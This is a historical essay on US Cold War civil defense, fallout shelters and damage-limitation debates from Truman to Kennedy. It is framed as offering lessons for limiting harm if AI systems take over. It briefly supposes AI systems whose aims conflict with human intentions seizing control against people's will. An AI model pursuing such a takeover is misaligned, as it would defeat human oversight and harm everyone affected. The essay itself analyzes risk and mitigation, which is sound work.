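# Nuclear civil defense, damage limitation and prevention in the Cold War, and what they show about surviving an AI takeover

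## The choice between preventing a nuclear war and surviving one

During the Cold War, from 1945 to 1991, the United States had two broad ways to spend money on reducing the danger of nuclear war. It could try to prevent a war, mainly by threatening retaliation and negotiating limits on weapons. It could also prepare for more of its people to survive one, with shelters, evacuation plans, defenses against incoming bombers and missiles, and forces able to destroy Soviet weapons on the ground. American governments did some of both throughout, but they never settled how much preparation for survival was worth paying for, or whether it made war more likely.

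### Blast, heat and fallout

A nuclear weapon's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut had a yield of about one kiloton. Cold War planners worried about Soviet weapons several thousand times more powerful.

The fireball expands so fast that it drives a wave of compressed air ahead of it. FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022), the US disaster agency's handbook for local officials, is based mostly on a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level. Within about half a mile, few buildings remain standing and very few people survive. From there to one mile, winds above 100 miles an hour destroy most wooden houses, while reinforced concrete tends to survive. Windows break up to about three miles away. These distances grow roughly with the cube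 root of the yield, so a weapon ten times as powerful does the same damage only about twice as far away.

*Background of Civil Defense and Current Damage Limiting Studies* (Romm, 1966) gives survival figures for the five-megaton bomb that Romm's employer, the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense, took as its standard Soviet weapon. Almost everyone within three miles dies. Between three and five miles, 60 percent of people survive the blast, and between five and seven miles, 95 percent do. A twenty-megaton bomb extends these distances by only about two miles, so an attacker does more damage with four smaller bombs than with one big one. Even in the heavy attack on cities, industry and bases that Romm described, 41 percent of the population lived where blast did no physical damage.

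Heat travels ahead of the blast. The flash burns exposed skin up to a few miles away and ignites anything flammable, and broken gas lines then feed the fires. Planners understood fire less than any other effect. FEMA considers firestorms unlikely in modern American cities but concedes that nobody understands nuclear fires well, and its scenarios only go up to 100 kilotons. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a much grimmer forecast by analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research arm, who studied the hydrogen bomb before its first test in 1952. They expected a five-megaton bomb to start a firestorm reaching four miles from the center. Nuclear winter, the effect of the smoke on the climate, became part of the debate only in the 1980s.

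The explosion also gives off a burst of radiation in its first minute, which is dangerous within about a mile. Fallout reaches much farther. When a weapon explodes near the ground, the fireball sucks up thousands of tons of soil, and the radioactive fragments of split atoms condense on it. Over the following hours, the soil falls as grains the size of sand or table salt, which give off penetrating gamma rays. When the fireball stays clear of the ground, there is little local fallout, as at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Romm estimated that a five-megaton ground burst would spread fallout over an area 350 miles long and up to 75 miles wide in a 25-mile-an-hour wind. His office wanted shelters everywhere because a different wind would carry the fallout somewhere else.

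The radiation from fallout fades fast. The chapter *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout* in Glasstone and Dolan's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977) gives the rule of thumb that the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the rate at some spot is 1,000 roentgens an hour (the roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure) one hour after the explosion, it falls to 100 at 7 hours, 10 at 49 hours (about two days) and 1 at 343 hours (about two weeks). The rule holds to within about 25 percent for the first two weeks and to within a factor of two for six months. It applies to a fixed quantity of fallout, so if a second weapon drops fresh material on the same spot, the rate rises again.

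So a person who can keep most of the radiation out for a few days has a good chance of surviving. A building's protection factor is the dose in the open divided by the dose inside. FEMA sets a factor of 10, which means one-tenth of the outdoor dose, as the minimum for an adequate shelter. Basements and the middles of large concrete buildings usually reach it, but cars and wooden houses without basements do not. The American program of the 1960s marked shelters with a factor of at least 40.

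Suppose fallout arrives six hours after the explosion and initially gives off 100 roentgens an hour. By Glasstone and Dolan's figures, a person in the open would receive 900 roentgens during the first day and 1,600 over five days.

| Protection factor | Dose in the first day (roentgens) | Dose over five days (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (open ground) | 900 | 1,600 |
| 2 (poor shelter) | 450 | 800 |
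| 10 (FEMA's minimum) | 90 | 160 |
| 40 (1960s standard) | about 23 | 40 |

Romm estimated that a dose of 450 roentgens would kill half of healthy adults and that 200 would make practically everyone too sick to work. He admitted that the doctors behind these numbers had very little experience to go on. Still, the difference between the second and third rows is the argument for fallout shelters. That argument doesn't apply to people close to an explosion, who would need a far more expensive blast shelter, strong enough to withstand the pressure.

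### The strategists' vocabulary

*Civil defense* means the non-military measures that protect a population, such as shelters, evacuation, warning and stockpiles. A typical case is the fallout shelter survey, in which military engineers searched existing buildings for usable space. By January 1966 they had found about 142 million shelter places.

*Counterforce* means attacks on the enemy's weapons, and *countervalue* means attacks on cities and industry. In a 1950s speech included in Burr's collection, General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, argued for counterforce. He wanted an immediate attack on 954 targets, including bomber bases, control centers and weapons stores, because he believed that professional soldiers are deterred by the prospect of losing the means to strike. SIOP-62, the first war plan to combine Air Force and Navy nuclear weapons, included countervalue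 attacks. It took effect in 1961 and assigned 199 cities to the forces on alert and 295 to the full force. The two kinds of attack are hard to separate in practice, since SIOP-62 targeted both weapons and cities, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it to kill about half the Soviet population.

*Deterrence* prevents an attack by threatening a response that would cost the attacker more than it could gain. In September 1963, Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that the United States needed enough force to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society. He took this to mean killing 30 percent of its people and wrecking 50 percent of its industry, and this became the standard of assured destruction. McNamara thought that meeting it would rule out a deliberate Soviet decision to start an all-out war and leave only the danger of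 miscalculation. Miscalculation is a large exception, and it is much of the reason to prepare to survive a nuclear war.

The threat works only if the forces behind it can survive a first attack and still retaliate, an ability strategists call a *second-strike capability*. McNamara's favorite example was the Polaris submarine. He backed a fleet of 41, each with 16 missiles, as a reserve that could threaten Soviet cities after a Soviet first strike. The Soviet Union also had some second-strike capability. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that even a surprise American attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet forces able to strike the United States.

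*Damage limitation* covers everything that would reduce the harm of a nuclear war once it began. Richard Purcell, in Global Security Review's *A History of Damage Limitation in U.S. Nuclear War Planning*, traces the term to McNamara, who included both offensive and defensive measures in it. Firing a missile at a Soviet missile silo and stocking a basement with water therefore both count as damage limitation. In the 1963 conversation McNamara asked for a separate tally of the forces that would protect the United States by destroying the Soviet weapons that threatened it. Romm told his audience that the phrase was exact and that limiting damage is "not damage denial", so tens of millions might die even if a program worked as designed.

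*Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Missile defense can undermine it. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and the United States can shoot down 100. Against a full Soviet attack the defense hardly matters, because 900 warheads get through. But if the United States strikes first and leaves only 150 Soviet warheads intact, the same defense cuts the retaliation to 50. The defense is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first. Soviet leaders can work this out too, and in a severe enough crisis they might fire before an expected American strike arrives. According to Global Security Review's history, the most compelling argument against damage limitation is that each side may prefer peace and still attack for fear that the other is about to.

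### When better odds of survival justify a higher risk of war

The expected loss from nuclear war is the probability that it happens, *p*, multiplied by the loss if it does, *L*. Prevention lowers *p* and damage limitation lowers *L*. If each affected only that one factor, the only dispute would be over which costs less, since cutting the probability by a quarter reduces the expected loss as much as cutting the loss by a quarter.

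The trouble starts when a program that lowers the loss also raises the probability. Say that it cuts the loss by a fraction *r* and raises the probability by a relative fraction *x*. The new expected loss is

(1 + *x*)*p* × (1 − *r*)*L*

and this is smaller than *pL* only if (1 + *x*)(1 − *r*) is below 1. Rearranged, the program helps only when

*x* < *r*/(1 − *r*).

Suppose there is a 3 percent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, so the expected loss is 3 million lives. A program that saves a quarter of those people (*r* = 0.25) reduces the death toll to 75 million and, if the probability of war doesn't change, the expected loss to 2.25 million. If the probability rises by a third, to 4 percent, the expected loss returns to 3 million and the program has no net benefit. Doubling the probability would cancel the benefit of a program that halves the death toll, while a rise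 of only a ninth would cancel the benefit of one that saves a tenth.

The starting probability drops out of the condition, so people who disagree about how likely war is can still agree on the break-even point. They need estimates of *r* and *x*, and *r* is easier to estimate because there were models of it. Romm reported one in which an attack designed to kill as many Americans as possible killed 144 million out of 210 million without shelters, and a full fallout shelter program saved almost 50 million of them. The model allowed for a tenth of the population ignoring the shelters and for many of the rest using them badly. That makes *r* about 0.35, so the program would save lives on balance unless it raised the probability of war by more than about half. The figure comes from an office arguing for its own budget, but the margin is wide.

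Estimates of *x* rested only on judgment about what leaders would do. Skeptics of damage limitation doubted that a president would act more boldly with 50 million American lives at risk instead of 80 million, so they thought the extra protection would add nothing to American credibility. But if leaders would behave no differently, then *x* is close to zero, and the protection would save 30 million lives in a war without making war much more likely. This reply works better for basement shelters than for counterforce weapons, which give an advantage to the side that strikes first. LeMay's view implies that *x* could even be negative, because the ability to destroy Soviet forces would make a Soviet attack less likely. The value of *r* can change too, since an adversary can build more warheads. McNamara's analysts would measure that contest by the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the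 defender must spend to keep damage constant for each dollar the attacker spends to raise it.

The formula also assumes that losses can be measured on a single scale, and much of the Cold War quarrel was about which scale to use. If losses are measured in deaths, a program that cuts them from 80 million to 50 million has an *r* of 0.375. Someone who thinks the country would be finished as a society in either case will put *r* near zero, and then almost any added risk of war is too much. The value of *r* also depends on whose losses are counted. American shelters would save no Russians or Poles, who would also face any added risk of war, so *r* shrinks when their deaths are included.

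### The question about AI

People who worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems whose aims conflict with human intentions gain effective control over the world against people's will, now face the same kind of choice. They can spend all the available money on preventing a takeover, or spend some of it on harm limitation, meaning measures to make the outcome less bad for people if one happens. Specific proposals for harm limitation are recent, and none has been tested. The nuclear record is worth consulting because the United States argued over its own version of the choice for more than four decades, with real budgets, detailed calculations and several crises that forced officials to say what they believed.

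## Evacuation, shelters and Herman Kahn's case, 1945 to 1960

For the first few years after Hiroshima, no other country had an atomic bomb, and American civil defense hardly existed. President Truman thought it was a job for states and cities. The armed forces avoided it because they expected it to take money from their already small budgets. In January 1948 a presidential commission predicted that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before 1953, according to *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1985). The Soviets tested one in August 1949. North Korea invaded the South the following June, and China joined the war in November. Some officials in Washington suspected that the war was a diversion before a Soviet attack on Europe, or even on the United States. In December 1950 Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration.

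### The $300 billion remark

In March 1951 the new agency asked Congress for $403 million, the first installment of a program that would eventually cost about $3 billion. It wanted $250 million of this for shelters. It planned to find usable space in existing buildings, improve it, and then build new shelters in the most likely target cities that still lacked them. Congress approved $31.75 million, about 8 percent of the request.

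The timing was bad, since the front in Korea had begun to stabilize and no attack on Europe had come. The appropriations committees also thought that the law left most of the work to the states, and that the agency should therefore train and advise people instead of buying things. The agency's officials were badly prepared too, and couldn't say what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save. One of them explained the figure as a good first start on a massive job.

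In Blanchard's account, the agency's director, Millard Caldwell, a former governor with no background in civil defense, did the longest-lasting damage. He told Congress that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion, close to the country's entire annual output. This was an offhand estimate for deep blast shelters for every American, which his agency did not intend to propose. Opponents soon treated it as the price of a merely adequate system and argued that spending a few million on anything less was foolish. That doesn't follow, because finding strong basements can save lives whether or not anyone digs deep shelters. But the agency helped its opponents by asking for the same $250 million in each of the next two years. Truman requested more than $1.5 billion for civil defense over three years and got an average of about $50 million a year.

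### From evacuation back to shelters

Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, agreed with the committees that civil defense belonged mainly to the states, and he shelved the shelter plans. That year the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon, and the American government soon began releasing information about its own hydrogen test of 1952. Hydrogen weapons produced so much more blast and heat than atomic bombs that Val Peterson, the new civil defense director, gave up on protecting people inside cities and saw no alternative but to get them out before the bombers arrived.

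This policy had only just become public when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific in March 1954. The test showed that fallout, which planners had thought of as a minor hazard close to the explosion, could be lethal over thousands of square miles. A family that had driven out of a city and was sitting in its car might be in more danger than one in a basement at the city's edge.

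The administration stayed with evacuation through 1954 and 1955 anyway. Under one plan, people would dig trenches along the highways during the evacuation and cover them with tarpaper when the warning came. The earth walls would have blocked some of the gamma rays, but the tarpaper would have blocked none. Peterson had to defend these plans to Representative Chet Holifield, whose subcommittee wanted a national shelter system, while the House appropriations committee criticized him for trying to do too much. Civil defense received an average of almost $65 million a year during Eisenhower's first term. By early 1957 the agency had changed its policy again and proposed a $32 billion shelter program.

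That August the Soviet Union fired the first successful intercontinental missile. A bomber took hours to reach an American city, but a missile would take about half an hour, which was too little time to evacuate the city. The shorter warning also made blast shelters less useful, because people have to be inside them before the explosion. Fallout shelters were less affected, because people some distance from an explosion would still have time to reach them afterwards.

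### The Gaither panel

Eisenhower responded to the $32 billion proposal by appointing a committee of outside experts, whose work went well beyond shelters. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), H. Rowan Gaither, the first chairman, told Eisenhower on November 4, 1957 that the committee had focused mainly on the deterrent. It delivered its secret report three days later, a month after Sputnik. The government declassified the report in 1973, and Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed it as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

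The panel reasoned that preventing war would protect city dwellers best, so it gave the highest value to making American retaliation more certain. It proposed spending $19 billion on this over five years. It wanted the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, to be able to get perhaps 500 planes off the ground within the warning time of an attack. It also wanted the planned initial force of intercontinental missiles increased from 80 to 600, and Polaris submarines delivered sooner and in greater numbers.

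A second group of measures had "somewhat lower than highest value" and would cost another $25 billion over the same five years. It included better air defenses, fallout shelters and a missile defense for cities. In an appendix comparing shelter programs, however, the panel gave the same figure for fallout shelters alone. The appendix's middle case assumed that 2,500 megatons got through, divided between military and civilian targets.

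| Program | Approximate cost | Casualties in this attack |
|---|---|---|
| No shelters | none | about half the population |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $25 billion | a little over a quarter |
| Fallout and blast shelters | $45 to 55 billion | about a tenth |

The middle row gives the panel's claim that fallout shelters would "save nearly half the casualties". The panel knew of no other defense likely to save more lives for the same money. It rejected evacuation because of its cost and practical problems, and it wanted a year of research before anyone decided on blast shelters. The fallout shelters would be spartan, with supplies for two or three weeks, and survivors would need stockpiles for another six to twelve months. Panel members thought sheltered people could survive, though they admitted knowing far too little about how industry would recover.

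The panel also thought shelters would strengthen deterrence. As long as Americans were completely exposed, both the Russians and the European allies might doubt that the United States would use its bombers unless it was attacked itself. Herman Kahn later built a much larger argument on this point.

The panel's forecasts weaken its case for shelters. It expected that sometime after 1970 an attack might destroy almost the entire urban population, even in blast shelters, so the $25 billion might buy good protection for only about a decade. It also warned that Soviet missiles could leave the American bomber force almost completely vulnerable by 1959. The feared "missile gap" never appeared. According to the foreword to the 1976 edition, the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational intercontinental missiles at the time of the report.

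### Why Eisenhower and Dulles refused

The National Security Council, the president's committee for defense and foreign policy, heard from the panel on November 7. Eisenhower asked what share of national output Americans would tolerate spending, and whether the panel wanted to bring back the economic controls he had abolished. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows that John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, worried more about Europe. He said that sheltering Americans while the British and French went without was "tantamount to losing our Allies". He also thought the Soviet Union might win the Cold War economically while the United States spent its resources preparing for a war that might never come.

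The main argument took place on January 16, 1958, when Leo Hoegh, who had succeeded Peterson, asked for a $22.5 billion fallout shelter program. He said it might save 50 million people, and he compared its price, about $125 a person, to a year of car insurance. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records the objections at length.

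Dulles said the country would be better off with shelters if a wave of the hand could create them, but he objected to what it would have to do to get them. He doubted that Americans could keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at once, and he thought a huge shelter program would signal a lack of faith in deterrence. Hoegh had argued that shelters would strengthen American diplomats, but Dulles expected the program to weaken them, because the many people still unprotected in the cities might want peace at any price.

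Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that if shelters did deter an attack, the Russians might strike before the shelters were finished. Other members disliked that the program left cities open to blast even though city taxpayers would pay for much of it. James Killian, the president's science adviser, reminded them that fallout shelters would also protect a city if the bombs fell on an air base outside it.

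Vice President Nixon asked the council to assume 60 million dead without shelters and 40 million with them. He thought the United States was finished either way. Eisenhower similarly thought that nobody could rebuild civilization even in two centuries after casualties on the scale the official studies estimated, and he pictured the United States and Russia as "two wounded giants doing nothing". He thought shelters would be useful only if air and missile defenses first reduced the damage to a manageable level.

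Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, replied that war might come despite the deterrent, and then the question would be whether the country could survive and rebuild. The council decided instead to keep the emphasis on retaliation and active defense and not to start the national program. It recorded in its formal decision that cost had not been the determining factor. In March it approved shelter research and a limited number of prototypes, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

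*Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history commissioned by FEMA, puts much of the blame for the weak American program on the indifference of presidents and Congress. That seems unfair to Eisenhower's council, whose members argued about shelters in detail. Their strongest objection was that the money and attention should go first to the retaliatory force, and the panel's own ranking also put that force first. Nixon's objection is much weaker because it gives no weight to 20 million lives.

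The government's next national plan asked states and towns to create shelters with federal advice, so people who wanted a shelter largely had to build their own. *The Atomic American* (Robey, 2017) describes Paul Pazery, a Pennsylvania man who spent four years and nearly $4,000 building two shelters for his family of six. At Hoegh's rate, the government could have sheltered the family for $750.

### Kahn's postwar states

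Herman Kahn was a physicist at RAND who gave long, joking lectures about nuclear war to military and academic audiences. He led the research behind RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) and expanded its argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He wanted to break the habit of treating every nuclear war as the end of the country, a view Nixon and Eisenhower had taken in private. One of his tables is titled "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states".

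| American dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The country had about 180 million people, so in the last row the great majority of Americans die. Kahn cared about the differences between rows. If poor preparation turns a war with 40 million dead into one with 80 million, it has caused a second disaster almost as bad as the first. This is true even if every recovery time in the table is wrong.

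The recovery times are much less well supported. Both columns climb in round numbers that roughly double from row to row, which suggests that they were chosen to illustrate a point rather than calculated with a model. RAND's economic work gave some support to the middle rows. Kahn's team divided the United States into an "A country", made up of the largest metropolitan areas, and a "B country" of smaller cities, towns and farms. They argued that even if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could feed itself and rebuild the A country in about ten years.

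Kahn also addressed the radiation that would linger for decades. He proposed grading food by its content of strontium-90, a radioactive element that settles in the bones. Children and pregnant women would get the cleanest food. Some of the most contaminated food would go to people over forty or fifty, who would probably die of something else before they developed bone cancer. He expected more birth defects and shorter lives, but concluded that the added tragedy "would not preclude normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors".

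Kahn openly listed seven optimistic assumptions behind the recovery estimates: the postwar political environment is favorable, survivors get through the first months and patch things up, the economy keeps its momentum, survivors can clear specific bottlenecks, "bourgeois" virtues survive, people accept workable standards for radiation and safety, and the effects left out of the study don't matter.

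Some of Kahn's conclusions are therefore more solid than others. The decay of fallout and the shielding value of a basement can be measured. His death tolls also depend on assumptions about how many weapons the Soviets have, where they aim them, how much warning Americans get and how many follow instructions. His recovery times depend on all of this and on the seven further assumptions, several of which are guesses about how people would behave after an unprecedented catastrophe. The assumption about neglected effects was especially vulnerable to new research, and research on nuclear winter challenged it in the 1980s.

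Many reviewers found the exercise disgusting. James Newman, writing in *Scientific American* in March 1961, wondered whether Kahn really existed and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine a reply, but its editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined and told him that it was more profitable to think about the thinkable. Kahn took the title of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), from that exchange. Kahn was still right that 40 million deaths are fewer than 80 million. A better reason for unease was that a neat table can make a guess look like a finding, and a president who expects the economy to recover from a nuclear war in ten years may take risks that he would otherwise refuse.

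### Three types of deterrence

Kahn wanted civil defense for more than insurance. He distinguished three things the United States might want to deter and thought they called for different preparations.

Type I deterrence prevents a direct attack on the United States by threatening retaliation. Type II prevents extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of Western Europe, by threatening a US first strike on the Soviet Union. Type III prevents smaller provocations by making them unprofitable, through limited military action or other responses in kind.

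Shelters matter most for Type II deterrence. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is fairly believable, because a country that has already been hit has little left to lose. A threat to start a nuclear war over Germany is much less believable if the Soviet reply would kill most Americans. Kahn asked Americans how many of their own dead they would accept to keep the promise to defend Europe, and their answers ranged from about 10 million to 60 million. He concluded that a president could make the threat believably if the country would lose 20 million people, but not if it would lose 160 million. He also worried that the Soviets might evacuate their cities in a crisis and then make demands. If Americans couldn't evacuate too, their president would have to bargain while the entire population was exposed.

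The evidence for all this is weak. Kahn's questions were informal, and what people call an acceptable loss in conversation doesn't show what a president would do. Dulles had considered the same prospect and expected shelters to make Americans more timid.

If Kahn is right, civil defense also carries a danger. It makes the American threat more believable by making an American first strike more likely, and Soviet leaders would have to plan for that. Rowen (1960), another RAND analyst, warned in a paper for Congress, *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, that a large expansion of offensive forces, air defenses and civil defense might make the United States look more threatening and the Soviets more likely to strike first. He preferred what he called deterrence plus insurance, which meant keeping the defenses in case war came anyway but relying mainly on direct defense abroad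 instead of threats to start a nuclear war.

### Schelling and the fear of surprise

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked with RAND, explained how such fears could reinforce each other in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and finding a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

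A simplified calculation with invented numbers helps show the role of shelters. Suppose a country loses 60 million people if it strikes first and suffers a weakened retaliation, 120 million if the enemy strikes first, and nobody if neither strikes. If its leaders put the chance of an imminent enemy attack at *q*, the expected deaths are 120*q* million if they wait and 60 million if they strike. Striking first therefore gives fewer expected deaths when *q* is above one half.

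Shelters that halve both losses, to 30 million and 60 million, leave the threshold at one half, so they don't make a panicked first strike any more attractive. A missile defense that works best against a weakened retaliation could instead cut the losses to 20 million and 100 million. The threshold would then fall to one fifth, and a much smaller suspicion of an attack would be enough to start a war.

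But this assumes that waiting does no harm if no attack comes. Suppose that waiting means giving up Western Europe, and that the president considers this as bad as losing 40 million lives. He would rather concede than strike first and lose 60 million people, but he would rather strike if shelters reduce that loss to 30 million. The shelters then give him Kahn's credible threat, but they also give Soviet leaders a new reason to attack before he carries it out. So even passive shelters can increase the risk of war, although mainly in crises where the alternative to fighting is a serious defeat.

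### Wohlstetter and the retaliatory force

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, thought that many people on both sides took the basic deterrent too much for granted. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1959), he wrote that a retaliatory force has to operate steadily and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy targets despite civil defense. Even a large force can fail at any of these steps, so the number of American bombs before a war is a poor guide to how many would land on the Soviet Union in retaliation.

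Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, applied this to the popular idea of "minimum deterrence", which held that a small force able to kill perhaps 10 million Russians was enough. The Soviet Union had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War and recovered. Soviet leaders might also prefer to attack and accept 10 million dead if they strongly suspected that an American first strike was coming and might kill 150 million of their people. Their remedy was to make retaliation large and nearly certain, with dispersed bombers, hardened missiles and, above all, command posts and communications that would still work after an attack.

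This is a reason not to put shelters first, because they do little to protect the retaliatory force. But Wohlstetter thought damage limitation was still needed even if retaliation was secure. He and Rowen wrote that war could still come by miscalculation, and that defenses and counterforce could then make the disaster significantly smaller. They also thought the economy could absorb another $10 billion or even $20 billion of defense spending a year without much harm to living standards, which was the kind of claim Eisenhower distrusted.

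Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had advised his government during the war, thought the balance was much less delicate. He argued in *Encounter* in 1961 that a surprise attack would have to destroy almost the whole American force at once, and that no sane Soviet leader would bet on succeeding. If Blackett was right, the case for spending more on retaliation was weaker than Wohlstetter believed, and the case for shelters depended on the risk of accidents and miscalculation, which no retaliatory force can rule out.

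As a first step, Kahn proposed a fairly modest civil defense budget of about $500 million, largely for radiation meters, research and the use of existing buildings. He could defend most of this spending without mentioning threats to strike first. Kennedy argued this way in 1961, when he asked Congress for shelters purely as insurance.

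## Kennedy's shelter program and the public dispute, 1961 to 1963

In *Urgent National Needs* (1961), a speech to Congress on May 25, Kennedy began by conceding much of what skeptics had said about civil defense for ten years. He said that it would not be cheap, that it could not guarantee protection against blast or deter a nuclear attack, and that new weapons might make it obsolete.

### Shelters as insurance

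Kennedy argued for funding shelters anyway. He thought deterrence depended entirely on retaliation. If the United States has forces that can survive an attack and destroy the Soviet Union in response, it doesn't need shelters to deter anyone, and if it lacks them, shelters are no substitute. But deterrence assumes "rational calculations by rational men", and Kennedy thought the twentieth century had given people good reason to expect an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accidental war. No retaliatory force can rule these out, and shelters would save lives if one happened, so he called shelters insurance that he hoped the country would never need.

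Kennedy's argument depends on shelters not changing the probability of war, just as buying fire insurance doesn't start fires. In the earlier notation, *x* must be zero, or at least small compared with the share of lives saved. Kennedy gave a reason to think that shelters wouldn't affect a Soviet leader who was coolly planning an attack, since that leader would base the decision on American missiles and bombers. He gave no reason to think that shelters wouldn't make an American president less cautious (insurers call this problem moral hazard), or that a nervous Soviet government wouldn't mistake a national shelter program for preparation to strike first. Either could cause a war by miscalculation, which is one of the kinds of war he wanted to insure against.

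Making this argument also meant giving up Kahn's main strategic reason for shelters, which was that they would make American threats over Europe more believable. Shelters can't do that if they change nobody's behavior.

Calling shelters insurance also does not settle how much to buy. The House Committee on Government Operations (1961), in *New Civil Defense Program*, accepted the comparison but expected that Americans would want more than minimal coverage once they understood the danger. Blanchard points out that officials in the 1970s used the insurance argument to justify much smaller budgets than Kennedy's.

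### Berlin and the backyard boom

Two months later, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy again called shelters insurance. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights of access to West Berlin. In his *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961), a television address on July 25, Kennedy requested another $3.2 billion for the armed forces, a larger Army and at least a doubling of draft calls. He also asked for $207 million to mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings and to improve the warning system. Because he combined the shelter program and the military buildup in one speech, listeners in Moscow had little reason to consider them separately.

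Congress approved the full $207.6 million. It had not given civil defense everything a president asked for since the Second World War.

Kennedy also said he hoped to tell every citizen in the coming months what steps to take "without delay" to protect his family. The government's new booklet of advice didn't come out until December, so for five months Americans relied largely on older pamphlets, magazines and salesmen. *When Bunkers Last in the Backyard Bloom'd*, an article in the history magazine American Heritage, puts the number of home shelters at about 1,500 when Kennedy took office. After the speech, officials handed out 22 million copies of a shelter manual from the Eisenhower years. There were 40 shelter manufacturers in July, and two months later there were 120 with government approval and hundreds without it. Many were local contractors who didn't specialize in shelters.

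Prefabricated shelters cost about $2,000 on average, and some were poorly built. A Dallas woman paid $2,500 for one whose roof caved in during the first heavy autumn rain, by which time the contractor had left town. One civil defense official inspected thirty home shelters and found that twenty-seven failed to meet the minimum requirements. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, the whole community wanted shelters, but three months later nobody had built one because the crawl spaces under the houses were too low and the water table was too high.

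Very few people built shelters elsewhere either. By November 19, only 19 of the 3.5 million people in Cook County, Illinois, had applied for a permit to build one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) gives one estimate of 200,000 home shelters nationwide by 1965, or one for every 266 households. Nobody knows the real number, because many owners hid their shelters. The House committee had written in September that public apathy was "merely a reflection of official apathy". Kennedy had ended the official apathy, but most people did no more than read the pamphlets.

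### False security

Shelter promoters invited criticism with their claims about survival. In September, civil defense spokesmen said that someone in a home shelter twelve miles from a hundred-megaton explosion had "an excellent chance" of survival. *Life* magazine estimated that 94 percent of Americans could survive an attack if everyone had a shelter, and Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, said 90 to 95 percent in a series of newspaper articles. In its secret report, the Gaither panel had projected casualties of more than a quarter of the population in its middle case, even with fallout shelters for everyone. Casualties include the injured, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the public estimates were clearly more optimistic.

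Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, called fallout shelters "a hoax on public opinion" in a speech that November. He said a fifty-megaton bomb exploded high in the air could start a firestorm a hundred miles across and turn every home shelter inside it into a "firetrap". Such bombs already existed, since the Soviet Union had tested some very large ones that autumn. The physicist James Van Allen said Libby's articles were "extremely dangerous" and gave people a false sense of security. Libby had also advertised the backyard shelter he built for $30, which a brush fire partly destroyed.

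*Time* magazine collected more opinions early in 1962. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, said the program "cannot protect—period". Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a shelter program would be prudent but feared basement and backyard shelters would be obsolete before people could finish them. On the other side, Kahn said civil defense could save millions of lives. Rogers Cannell, who ran emergency planning research at the Stanford Research Institute, complained that some scientists looked for insurmountable problems "so they can stop working on them".

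Kennedy's *Letter to the Chairmen of the Senate and House Appropriations Committees* (1962) contains a more useful reply. He wrote that his advisers had reviewed the effects of nuclear war and found that fallout shelters could save large numbers of lives "under a wide range of attack assumptions". If the Soviets explode bombs high in the air to spread fire, people in suburban shelters may die, but a town 150 miles away gets little fallout and may be unharmed. If the bombs explode near the ground, that town needs shelters against fallout. Its residents can't know in advance which kind of attack to expect. Piel was therefore right that a particular shelter might be useless, but Melman was wrong to say that none could protect anyone. This is a decent reason to spend a few dollars a person on existing basements and a much weaker one for a family to spend $2,000.

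### Shelters as a signal

Former President Herbert Hoover opposed all fallout shelters, public or private. In a speech that December, he said Americans should "keep our heads up looking for honorable solutions" instead of digging. Other critics worried that too much "shelter rattling" would provoke the Soviet Union. Time argued that both this worry and the claim that shelters deter attack missed the main point, which was that shelters could save lives. But this doesn't answer the critics, who worried that shelters might help cause the war in which they would save those lives.

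Kennedy answered that shelters had nothing to do with deterrence, but his supporters kept undermining that claim. Steuart Pittman, whom he had put in charge of civil defense at the Pentagon, said that building shelters gave Americans an opportunity "to demonstrate their will to face up to thermonuclear war". Other advocates argued that a protected population would discourage a Soviet attack and let the United States resist nuclear blackmail. Anyone who believes this must also believe that shelters affect the probability of war. They may think shelters lower it, but whether a firmer American stand over Berlin makes war less likely depends on which side backs down.

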